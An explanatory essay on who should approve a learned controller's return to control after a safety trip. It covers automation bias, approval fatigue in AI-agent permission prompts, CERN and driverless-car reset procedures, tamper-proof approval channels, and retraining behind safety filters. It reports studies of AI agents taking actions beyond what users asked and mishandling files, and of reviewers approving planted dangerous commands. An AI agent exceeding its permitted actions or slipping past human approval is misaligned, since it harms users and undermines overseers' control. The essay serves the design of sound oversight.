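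Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a mistake. The 560 assessments include those where the advice was right, so when it was wrong, the pathologists must have abandoned correct judgements more than 7% of the time.

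*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed wrong advice from an AI decision aid in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which at a plant would mean keeping a sound controller off.

Much of the evidence comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't find it all tested experts on tasks that suited their jobs, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. An engineer who will have to deal with the next accident may well be more careful than an online worker, though the mammogram results are a reason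 not to assume so.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what makes reviewers more or less careful by asking 2,784 people to check ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. Having to supply corrections made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and right, so they missed more errors but their overall accuracy did not fall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

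The kind of error mattered more than any of these factors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they couldn't spot without understanding the rules for classifying emissions. By analogy, an operator might notice that someone had entered the wrong pressure limit, but not that a network responds badly to one unusual combination of normal readings.

### Approving the same thing again and again

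AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages, often ask a person's permission before they act, so they provide a lot of recent evidence on repeated approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the AI company's experiment on its own programming agent, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

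Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If these testers refused 13.6% of faulty controllers and 3% of sound ones, and one interlock trip in ten came from a persistent fault, their approval would lower the probability of a fault only from 10% to 9%.

Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. That 5% may be the more relevant figure for a plant that already has good software checks.

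Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with automated review, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also in a test environment, where a mistake would have had little consequence for them. Anthropic found that real users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most of the requests were probably safe, and a user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people don't approve everything automatically.

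Hospitals have had similar trouble with alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. Thirty studies reported negative effects and 14 reported positive ones. Staff who received too many false alarms sometimes ignored or disabled the alarms.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue: clinicians may have too much work and too many uninformative alerts, or they may stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. If overload is the problem, a plant should give confirmers fewer requests or more help, but if repetition is the problem, even a confirmer with plenty of time could start approving requests without thinking when the trip is familiar.

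*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a tired reviewer more often can make a system less safe. Suppose an interlock trips 300 times in a month, and ten of those trips involve faults. If a reviewer sees only the ten most suspicious trips, which include eight of the faults, and catches 60% of those eight, the reviewer will catch about five. If the reviewer has to check all 300 trips and catches only 10% of the faults, the total falls to one.

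But people who get fewer approval requests do not necessarily answer them more carefully. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve every action, a second saw only the actions that an automated reviewer had flagged, and a third set rules in advance for which actions needed approval.

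| Group | Average requests per person | Approval of requests for excessive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| Automated reviewer | 10.0 | 46% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 67% |

People who set their own rules received fewer requests than the first group but approved more of the excessive actions they saw. The sessions were a weak test of fatigue because they lasted only about 11 minutes. Some approvals may have been reasonable, since nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that the check works.

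### Approving a return and taking over by hand

These experiments tested whether people notice a bad suggestion or action, not whether they could do the work themselves if the automation stopped. A person who takes over an aircraft by hand has to understand the situation within seconds and then fly. Approving a return is a different task, because the person can leave the fallback in control while judging whether the network is fit to resume. An engineer who can't fly may be able to find a flaw in the network that a good pilot might miss.

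*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents act without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt them more often. Counting only approvals would therefore misrepresent how closely experienced users supervise their agents.

The agent experiments also differ somewhat from a return decision. In the experiments, dangerous actions appeared without warning among ordinary ones, whereas after a trip the person confirming the return knows that something has already happened. That should make people more alert, but the advantage will fade if most trips are nuisances, as it did for the Therac-25's operators.

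### Whether people have time to judge

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. Control aims to prevent failures by setting limits before a system runs or intervening while it runs. Oversight usually involves looking for failures, correcting them, or giving people reasons to avoid them in future, and it takes place through management and policy or after the event.

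They argue that real-time human control is often infeasible, because many systems act faster than a person can understand and respond. Their example is a car's fuel injection. The rover's network is another, since it issues ten commands a second, and at top speed the rover would hit an obstacle 0.48 m away in 0.6 seconds. In such systems, having a person approve decisions the computer has already made gives only an appearance of oversight.

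Human judgement is better suited to deciding on a return than on a trip, because the return is usually less urgent. The monitor has already dealt with the immediate danger, and the latch keeps the learned controller off for as long as the fallback can run the plant. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the latch provides the control and the person provides the oversight. The person can spend an hour studying the recorded event, which would have been impossible at the moment of the trip.

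This argument fails when the fallback cannot last, as with a hovering drone or a patient whose insulin pump is off. Even when there is time, people may not use it. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when under pressure to finish. Manheim and Homewood say that oversight depends above all on the ability to detect failures. Extra time does not provide that ability by itself, and two weeks were not enough at Tyler.

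### What makes a check better

The person confirming the AI's return to control should see the recorded cause of the trip. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the request for approval showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The prompt "Rover ready, resume?" has the same defect. A better screen would show the rejected command and where it would have taken the rover, both of which are already in the trip record. These reports show that missing information can cause harm, but not how many more faults a person would catch with the full trip record.

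The order in which people see information also matters. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide seems to partly counter the influence of a system's answer, although people like the system less. Alternatively, people can form their own view before they see the answer. An engineer could therefore look at the trip record before the software's diagnosis. It is less clear whether the diagnosis should come with an explanation. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* calls the effect of different explanation formats on medical decisions unclear, which is why its researchers tested them.

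Only one case supports replaying a recorded trip through the controller, but it is strong evidence. The Tyler physicist found the fault only after reproducing the operator's keystrokes at her speed; the engineers' general tests had missed it. Replay is easier with a learned controller if the system has recorded every input. But if a false sensor reading caused the trip, the replay will contain the same false reading, so someone still has to check the sensor.

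Requiring a written reason could help or do harm. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention when they must account for their decisions, but may also avoid overruling a system if they then have to file a report. Beck and colleagues' experiment supports the second point, since people rejected fewer figures when rejecting one meant more work. A plant should therefore require a reason for approving as well as for refusing, and make both answers take about the same time. None of these studies tested that arrangement on decisions about returning control.

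The evidence for a minimum delay is mixed. Beck and colleagues' statistical model linked more time on the task with higher accuracy, but a simple comparison showed almost no relationship. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often pathologists gave up a correct judgement, though it made the resulting errors larger. A delay prevents an instant click, but the person confirming can spend that time doing something else.

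Testing confirmers with known faults has better support. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered system errors during training became better at spotting them later. Such tests also measure d, which designers otherwise have to guess. Anthropic's experiment ran them safely by changing only the text of the request, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. A plant could run them in a simulator, using recorded trips from a version of the network with a known flaw.

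Estimating d, the share of faults an engineer catches, would take a fair number of tests. If an engineer catches 12 of 20 planted faults, the estimate of d is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Measuring r requires including sound controllers in the tests.

A high d is not enough if people skip some reviews or can't repair what they find. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure that multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. If somebody properly examines 90% of trips, catches 60% of the faults and fixes 80% of those, the check removes

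0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 43%

of persistent faults. The inequality for the cost of waiting would need this lower figure in place of d.

### Keeping people able to run the plant

Operators get less practice running the plant without a learned controller as the controller improves. Suppose the controller trips once a month and the fallback runs for ten minutes. An operator who works a quarter of all shifts will see the fallback in use for about half an hour a year. If the fallback fails, that operator may have to run the plant by hand.

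Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They trace this problem to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As automation improves, operators lose skill and awareness of the system, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. Some of the paper's recent evidence comes from people using AI to write essays or code, so it is only suggestive for plant operators.

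Skill loss affects manual takeover most directly. It can also weaken approvals, because someone who rarely sees the plant running on its fallback may not know what normal operation looks like. But a person approving a return usually has time to consult records or a colleague.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and displays that help them catch up with what the system has been doing. They ask organisations that use these systems to rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue, and keep their professional skills in use. A plant could keep those skills in use by scheduling regular shifts on the fallback or under manual control. It would lose some performance during those shifts, but staff would find out whether the fallback still worked.

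Another proposal is to test staff before the AI goes into service. Sterz and colleagues note that critics of human oversight want evidence that people can do the job before any rule relies on them. For a chemical plant, a test might require staff to switch the AI off, bring the process under stable manual control within 30 minutes, and run it safely for 72 hours. Staff could pass this test of manual takeover without being able to tell a sound network from a faulty one, so the planted-fault test would have to cover that separately.

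Staff would need to repeat both tests, since skills fade and plants change. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions when something goes wrong. This design depends on somebody noticing, which may not happen if the owner starts using the car for deliveries with nobody inside.

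## Who should confirm the return

The person who notices that a machine has stopped may not be the right person to restart it. Before a learned controller resumes, someone has to establish that nobody is in danger, that the plant is steady, and that whatever caused the trip no longer makes the controller unsafe. The evidence for these three conditions is in different places. A technician beside a robot arm can see whether a colleague's hand is within its reach, and an operator in the control room can see whether pressures have settled across the plant. An engineer looking for a flaw in the controller's neural network needs the trip record and a computer to replay it, and may be in another city.

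In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the taxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Anyone standing beside the car would have known that it must not move, unlike an engineer checking the software from an office with no view of the street.

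The table compares seven possible confirmers at a typical site.

| Confirmer | Can usually see | Usually cannot see | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on shift | Readings and alarms across the plant | People near the machine; flaws in the network | Production lost during the shift |
| Technician at the machine | People, leaks, jams, worn parts | The rest of the plant; flaws in the network | Physical danger; calls from the control room |
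| Engineer responsible for the learned controller | The trip record, the software version, replayed commands | Conditions on site | Reluctance to find fault with their own work |
| Independent safety officer | Past trips; whether staff followed the procedure | Much of the technical detail | Blame for an accident, with little reward for production |
| Two people together | Whatever either can see | Whatever both miss | Each may rely on the other |
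| Remote centre | Camera views and data from many machines | Anything outside the sensors' view | A queue of other requests |
| Outside authority | Company reports; patterns across companies | Events as they happen; data a company withholds | Public and political demands |

The engineer is the person most likely to find a flaw in the network, but finding one may mean admitting a mistake. A safety officer has no such conflict of interest but may be unable to interpret the replay. The officer is therefore more useful for checking that the engineer has tested the controller and recorded the result than for repeating the diagnosis.

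### At the valve or from the control room

The process industries have long disagreed about where a person should stand when resetting a safety system. The reset clause in IEC 61511, described earlier, leaves this to the plant's safety specification. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis, says on its Functional Safety Podcast that the operator most often clicks a button on a screen in the control room. Each valve usually has its own button, because a plant restarts in steps and opening ten valves at once could be dangerous.

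The alternative is a handle on the solenoid that controls the shutdown valve. After a trip, the solenoid stays in its safe position until someone walks out and lifts the handle. This needs no programming and makes someone look at the equipment, but it sends that person towards a process that has just gone wrong. After the 2005 disaster at BP's Texas City refinery, companies tried to keep people away from hazardous equipment, and some control rooms are now half a mile or more from the plant.

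People also defeat the handles. Marszal describes operators who bent a coat hanger to hold one up so the solenoid could not drop into its safe position.

At a chemical plant in Ohio, freezing rain jammed every handle at once and locked the solenoids in place. The storm also cut the power, which stopped the pumps while the fired heaters were still hot. The safety system, running on backup power, commanded the shutdown valves to close, but they could not move. Operators made the plant safe with the ordinary control valves, and the company then began removing the handles.

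This is one engineer's account of an unnamed plant, so it gives little evidence of how often such incidents happen. But it shows that a device meant to prevent a careless restart can also prevent a trip. A reset key for a learned controller should therefore only be able to permit a return. If the key jams, freezes or breaks, the interlock must still be able to take authority away.

Refineries often divide the job of restarting a pump between two people. The control-room operator resets the safety logic, which does not start the pump, and a field operator then starts it by hand at the machine. The walk to the machine is a small burden because some of these pumps start only once in several years. A learned controller could return in the same way, with a technician confirming at the machine that the area is clear before the control room restores the controller's authority. If the controller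 trips several times a day, however, the walks account for much of the time lost to waiting.

### The worker who applied the lock

*The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a rule from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, sets out who must confirm that people are out of a machine before it restarts. Workers who service the machine put locks on the switches or valves that cut off its energy. Before the locks come off, workers must inspect the area and check that everyone is clear. The worker who applied a lock normally removes it, and workers must tell affected colleagues before the machine starts.

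When a group works on a machine, each authorised worker adds a personal lock to a shared device or lockbox. The machine can't start until every worker has removed their lock. Nobody in a control room has to work out whether everyone has left, because each worker is responsible for their own safety.

The rule generally covers servicing and maintenance, not normal production, so a trip alone does not require a lock. The rule does apply if someone has to reach into the danger zone to free a jammed part. Removing the lock afterwards confirms only that the worker is out of the way.

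OSHA does not count push buttons and selector switches as devices that isolate energy. Like them, the latch that blocks a learned controller's commands is usually part of a control circuit. A technician who relied on that latch while reaching into a robot arm could still be hurt, because the fallback controller is in control and may move the arm.

### New beam at the Large Hadron Collider

At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, the approval needed to restart the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) depends on what went wrong. The LHC's beams are powerful enough to damage the machine, so when its protection system detects a danger, fast magnets steer them out of the ring and into an absorber block. No learned controller is involved, but staff must similarly decide when to resume.

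Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, CERN (2007) adopted the principle that nobody would inject new beam until they understood whether the last dump had worked correctly. *External Post-Operational Checks for the LHC Beam Dumping System*, by Magnin, Baggiolini and colleagues, describes the software that helps enforce this principle. After every dump, the software checks the currents in the magnets, the timing of the triggers and the particles lost along the way. If a check fails, a latch blocks injection. Only someone with the role assigned to that check can clear the latch, so the crew has to contact the relevant expert.

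At the LHC, shift crews could clear non-critical failures, such as missing data from the beam-loss monitors. Only experts could clear critical ones, such as an abnormal current in the magnets that eject the beam. Giulia Papotti, who worked on LHC operations, describes this division of work in *Operation's point of view on handling Machine Protection issues* (2013).

A plant could decide who confirms a learned controller's return in the same way. An operator might approve the return after a brief loss of data with a known cause, but an engineer would have to approve it after the controller issued an unsafe command.

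One fault at the LHC shows why the confirmer needs more than one kind of evidence. During maintenance, someone entered a wrong setting for a test mode, which made the ejection magnets fire one turn of the beam too early. The magnets pulsed properly, the triggers were synchronised, and no monitor recorded losses. Only an image of where the beam landed revealed the problem. An expert who looked only at the magnets would have had no reason to refuse to confirm the return.

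In 2012, a power converter tripped and disturbed the collider's beam. The beam-loss monitors triggered a dump, but the interlock on the magnets' power supplies responded about 70 milliseconds after the beam had gone. The shift crew told the protection and converter experts and waited for their approval before running the collider again. A panel later decided to lower a threshold on the converter for future operation.

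Approval did not always require a known cause. When the system protecting the superconducting magnets tripped, the on-call expert would sometimes say the reason was unclear but the protection had worked, so the crew could carry on while the analysis continued. Papotti considers this safe. Phan and colleagues similarly argue that automatic return is safe if the monitor and fallback work, but here a person has checked the protection first. An engineer could approve a learned controller's return on the same basis if the interlock tripped with its full margin and the approval recorded the cause as unknown. A second unexplained trip would deserve a much closer look.

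That reasoning fails when the protection itself has weakened. In 2011, a bad temperature sensor and a wiring fault left one part of the LHC with only one of its three protections working. Papotti cites this as a case where operation stopped.

CERN still analyses every high-energy dump, according to *Automated evaluation of LHC proton losses during high-energy beam dumps* (2023), which describes a tool with separate thresholds for more than 3,600 beam-loss monitors. A "not OK" result from the tool helps the engineer in charge diagnose the dump but does not block operation, according to the minutes of CERN's *241st Machine Protection Panel Meeting (LHC)* (2023). This is a sensible way to introduce a new check, because a false alarm takes up a few minutes of attention and does not stop the collider.

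### Releasing a stopped driverless car

The person allowed to move a stopped driverless car often cannot judge its software. In April 2026, California adopted rules to carry out a 2024 state law that gives a remote operator the ability to immobilise a car and lets emergency officials move it or have it moved. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

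Under the rules, an immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The company must report how long the car stood there, what it tried before a person took over, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle.

A firefighter is therefore well placed to decide that a car must get out of the way, but cannot tell whether the software should drive again. The company's engineers should make that decision, and moving the car by hand gives them time to do so.

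The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, which the European Commission (2026) amended in March, keep the human driver close. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex covers vehicles that allow manual driving after the automated system has brought them to a safe stop. It limits manual driving to 6 km/h, about a brisk walking pace. The driver may stand outside with a remote control, but must be within 10 metres and have the vehicle in direct sight. Unless it has failed, the automated system must keep watching for obstacles and help the driver stop. (A vehicle that people can drive faster than this falls into a different category.)

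Much of what remote centres do is advise software that is still in control, so there is no authority to return. A United Nations working document listed by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes remote intervention as support for tactical decisions while the automated system continues to do all the driving. Someone who tells a waiting taxi that it may cross a dark junction is answering a question about the road, and the software keeps control throughout.

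France requires anyone who intervenes remotely in a vehicle's driving to have authorisation and a driving licence for that type of vehicle, according to DGITM (2024), the transport ministry's infrastructure directorate. It also gives a separate supervisor the job of checking that operators follow the procedures. A licence is good evidence that someone can read a traffic scene, but it doesn't show whether they can diagnose a neural network.

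An outside authority works more slowly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can now reduce a company's fleet size, operating area or hours, or require a person in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it fixed the problem. This process suits a flaw that affects a whole fleet, but it would be far too slow for each stopped car. After a Pony.ai test car crashed in October 2021, the DMV revoked the company's permit and took about a year to let its cars back on the road with safety drivers.

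A regulator that approves returns also depends on what the company reveals. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown a video of the 2023 crash but paused it before the car dragged the pedestrian. Such a regulator therefore needs the original records rather than a presentation about them.

### Whether one person can answer for everything

One person is enough to confirm the return on a small machine. An engineer standing beside the warehouse rover can look for people, measure the brakes, and replay the trip on a laptop. In a large plant, nobody can stand at the reactor, watch the control-room screens, and test the network at the same time, and few people are competent at all three.

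One person can still give the final command after collecting the other answers, but each person should have a veto over the matter they can judge and should leave the rest of the form blank. If the technician refuses because a colleague is behind the machine, approval from the process operator and the engineer does not outweigh that refusal.

Having two people answer the same question can also help. In the earlier example, one engineer's approval lowered the probability of a persistent fault from 10% to 5.3%. If a second, equally good engineer judges independently and both must approve, it falls to 2.7%, but the pair will refuse 36% of sound controllers, up from 20%. If the second engineer simply agrees with the first, the probability stays at 5.3% and the plant pays the second engineer for no benefit. Two engineers looking at the same replay are likely to lower it to somewhere between 2.7%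 and 5.3%.

More confirmers also mean a longer wait. With the exponential model used earlier and a mean response of half an hour each, three people who start together will take 55 minutes on average. If each waits for the one before, they will take 90. For a fallback that lasts two hours, the chance of running out of time is

- 1.8% with one confirmer,
- 5.4% with three working at once,
- 24% with three working in sequence.

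A plant that needs several approvals should therefore request them all as soon as the interlock trips. But someone has to repeat the check for people near the machine immediately before the return, because a person can walk in while the engineer is still studying the record.

### A channel the learned controller cannot write to

A rule that a person must approve the return is only as reliable as the mechanism that carries the approval. If the approval is a value in memory that the learned controller's computer can change, a programming error can restore the controller without anyone's consent. The plant would appear to have a human check, but control could return automatically without meeting any condition.

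The remedy is to keep the approval signal off the controller's computer. With a local key, a wire runs from the switch to the interlock's own logic, and only that logic operates the relay that connects the learned controller to the actuators. The controller's computer may read whether the relay is open, so that it knows when its commands have no effect, but it has no connection that would let it close the relay.

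The confirmer's screen needs the same separation. The trip record should come from the monitor, and at least one important reading should reach the confirmer by another route.

Recent government guidance supports this separation, though it does not discuss return after a trip in these terms. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with agencies from Australia and five other countries. The document warns that attackers can manipulate AI models and software to bypass safety measures. It recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses. It also recommends that operators log the AI's actions under an identity distinct from that of any user or ordinary machine. An investigator could then see from the log whether a person or the controller had issued a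 reset.

The voluntary guidance holds that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. It says that AI such as large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants, because they can produce plausible but false information. This is a reason not to have an LLM confirm the return, and to have an engineer read the trip record itself, not only an LLM's summary of it.

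### A key or a remote command

A physical key requires somebody to be there and works when the network is down. But it records only that someone turned it, and an operator may leave it in the lock for convenience. It also doesn't let an expert who is elsewhere take part.

A remote command can identify its sender, and a specialist can often be reached in minutes. To make the command trustworthy, designers could have the interlock give each trip a new number. The engineer's device would sign a message containing that number, the approved software version and an expiry time, and the interlock's own processor would check the signature. Each approval would then work for only one trip and one version of the network. If the message has to pass through the controller's computer, a fault there could delay or destroy it but not create a valid one. The plant would stay on its fallback until a valid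 message arrived, which is acceptable for as long as the fallback lasts.

Remote approval has its own drawback, because it needs a way into the plant's network. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the plant without giving outside systems permanent access. A plant can combine remote and on-site confirmation without an inbound connection. It sends the trip record to the engineer, who studies it and reads a single-use code to the operator over the telephone. The operator checks that the process is steady, hears from the technician that the area is clear, and enters the code on the interlock's own panel.

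### When the right person is missing

OSHA's lockout rule keeps a check in place when the person who should confirm is absent. If the worker who applied a lock is unavailable, the employer may have it removed, but only under a documented procedure that is as safe as having the worker remove it. The employer must verify that the worker is not on the premises, make every reasonable effort to contact them, and make sure they know the lock has been removed before they return to work. In a letter reproduced by J. J. Keller (2000), OSHA allows a master key on these terms, though it prefers one person, one lock and one key.

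For a learned controller, the equivalent is a named deputy who has passed the same tests as the engineer, not a supervisor who has the password but can't read the trip record. Shift changes also need a procedure, as OSHA requires for locks. Otherwise the new crew may see a controller waiting for approval and not know that the last crew had doubts about it.

If no deputy is available either, the controller should stay off as long as the fallback can cope. But some safe states do not last. Marszal gives the example of an electrolyser, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. A vent opens if the hydrogen pressure rises too high, but if the vent stays open too long, air can flow back in and form an explosive mixture, so the valve may have to close automatically. He considers such cases rare. Even then, the vent can close without a learned controller regaining its authority, so designers can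 automate the closing and still leave the return of control to a person.

If staff disagree about the return while the fallback is safe, the default should be that one competent person's refusal keeps the controller off until a more senior engineer gives a prompt second opinion. If the fallback is about to run out, staff should follow the plan the designers made for that case, because people arguing while an aircraft circles are unlikely to devise a good one.

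Commercial pressure can distort the decision even if nobody gives an improper order. Marszal says that staff rush to restart a heater after a trip because a quick restart may avoid lost production, and that some skip purging it of gas first. In her slides, *OP view on handling Machine Protection issues* (2013), Papotti asks whether the LHC's coordinators will support a crew that dumps the beam as a precaution or regret the lost efficiency. She advises that it is better to lose three hours than three months. On those figures, three-hour stops are worthwhile if at least one in about 730 prevents a three-month repair.

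A crew that expects blame for every lost hour will not make that calculation. Managers can help by setting the conditions for refusal before a trip and by not tying the confirmer's pay to output. They should also watch for latches that trip too often, because approval fatigue begins when operators clear latches without correcting anything. Papotti's slides quote a colleague who said that operators mostly cleared one kind of injection latch this way.

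### Who answers for a wrong approval

CISA asks organisations to define roles clearly so that responsibility is not confused after an incident. A single signature under "safe to resume" creates that confusion, because if the controller then injures someone, the operator who signed may have known only that the pressure was normal.

A better record names each person and states what they confirmed and what evidence they had. American lockout rules already require part of this. OSHA requires each lock to identify the worker who applied it, and the shipyard version of the rule, as published on FindLaw, requires a log of who applied and who removed each one. For a learned controller, the log would also need the software version and the reason for the trip.

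With such a record, a technician would be accountable for whether the area was clear, and the engineer for whether the tests supported the diagnosis. Neither should be liable for a fault that nobody could have found from the information the company provided. Leveson and Turner made the same point about the Therac-25's operators.

The company remains accountable for choosing the confirmers, training them, and giving them the time and the power to refuse. Similarly, under California's rules, police issue the notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. A company that could blame whichever remote operator pressed "resume" would have less reason to fix the software or hire enough operators.

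## Controllers that learn from being overridden

Most of the designs described so far restore the same controller that they removed. Phan and colleagues instead retrain the network while the fallback runs the plant, so the controller that resumes should be less likely to repeat its mistake. However, nobody has tested the retrained network, and an approval for the earlier version may mean little once the network has changed.

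### Retraining while the fallback is in control

After a trip, the network goes on proposing commands that have no effect on the plant. At every control step, the retraining program does four things:

1. It takes the plant's current state and the network's proposed command, and adds a little random noise to the command to make the examples more varied.
2. It simulates the plant for one step to find out what that command would have done.
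3. It scores the command and adds the example to a pool.
4. It adjusts the network's weights using examples from the pool.

For the rover, the score for each step is

- −20,000 if the command would cause a trip,
- 10,000 if the rover reaches the target,
- −1 − 20D otherwise, where D is the distance to the target in metres.

Three metres from the target, the penalty for an ordinary step is 61 points. The penalty for a trip equals that of 328 such steps, which is more than two typical runs.

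The pool starts full of examples from the original training, and new ones gradually replace them. Phan and colleagues found that this made learning more stable. Training the network to copy the fallback's commands instead might have made it copy the fallback's poor performance as well.

### What the 2019 simulations found

In the rover tests, the fallback was in control for a total of 70,974 steps across the 456 runs with a trip, which gave the same number of updates. Phan and colleagues then tested four versions of the network without the fallback, each from the same 1,000 starting points.

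| Updates | Runs with a trip | Ran out of time | Reached the target | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 | −9,137 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 | −9,969 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 | −5,315 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 | −684 |

The final version was better on all four measures, but the improvement was not steady. After 20,000 updates the network tripped less often, yet its average score was worse, even though that score includes the penalty for trips. A controller released at that point would have been safer but poorer at its job. (With 1,000 runs each, the fall from 100 trips to 79 could also be partly luck.)

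Continuing the original training did not have the same effect. After another 71,000 steps, 108 runs had a trip, and after another three million, 78 did. Phan and colleagues explain that retraining concentrates on the states that matter most, near the trip boundary and near where the rover actually is. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the network may partly have learned the layout of that one field.

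The insulin controller improved faster. It tripped in 250 of its first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In separate tests without the fallback, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. The published table lists only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 trips that each led to retraining.

Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained both this controller and one for an inverted pendulum. After only 28 trips and 4,477 updates, the pendulum network's failures fell from 976 in 1,000 tests to none. Networks this weak have a lot of room to improve, so the rover result better indicates how much an engineer might gain. In all three cases, the retraining program also used an exact model of the plant, which engineers never have for a real plant.

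### Why silent correction hides the mistake

Retraining depends on what the system records when it overrides a command. Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training new pendulum controllers, using two learning algorithms and a million steps for each. One replaced every unsafe command with the fallback's command, recorded the replacement as the training example, and let the run continue. The other recorded the unsafe command with a penalty and then ended the run safely.

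The controllers that had learned only from corrected commands issued an unsafe command in all 1,000 tests, after about 15 of a possible 500 steps. The controllers that had received penalties never issued one. Replacing unsafe commands with random safe ones worked no better than replacing them with the fallback's commands.

Suppose the rover's network proposes a constant speed close to an obstacle, and the fallback brakes instead. If the system records only the braking and its safe result, the network learns that braking works there but has no example showing that a constant speed is dangerous. If the system records the network's proposal with the result of the braking, the example is misleading, because holding a constant speed appears to have slowed the rover. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason to train the part of the system that estimates an action's value on the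 command the plant actually carried out.

Some learning algorithms nevertheless need the action the network itself proposed, because they can learn only from what the current version chose to do. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain that such an algorithm in effect treats the safety filter as part of the world. The network can then come to depend on the filter.

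In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence in a simulated task where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything. Some versions of the network trained with a safety filter, and some received a penalty that grew with the difference between the network's command and the safe one.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
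| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

Once the filter was gone, the network that had trained with silent corrections did worse than one that had trained with no protection. Nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty. The filter was still useful because it prevented collisions during training.

The size of the penalty matters too. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250. Trained with a small penalty, it scored 214 with the filter and 31 without it. Trained with a penalty ten times larger, it scored 211 either way. But every version broke some limits without the filter, so training with a penalty doesn't justify removing the filter.

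*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps one record of the executed commands, to learn how the plant behaves, and another of the network's original proposals, with a penalty for any correction, to learn how to control it.

### The case for training without a penalty

Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the network doesn't need to learn about safety. An ideal filter blocks every command that would make the plant unrecoverable and no others. They prove that a network trained behind such a filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe controller, even if it is never penalized for proposing unsafe commands. In simulated driving tasks, their best approximation of an ideal filter prevented every violation during training, and the network's final score matched or beat those of networks trained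 without a filter. *FAITH* (2026) also leaves safety out of the task score and lets the network adapt to the filter's interventions.

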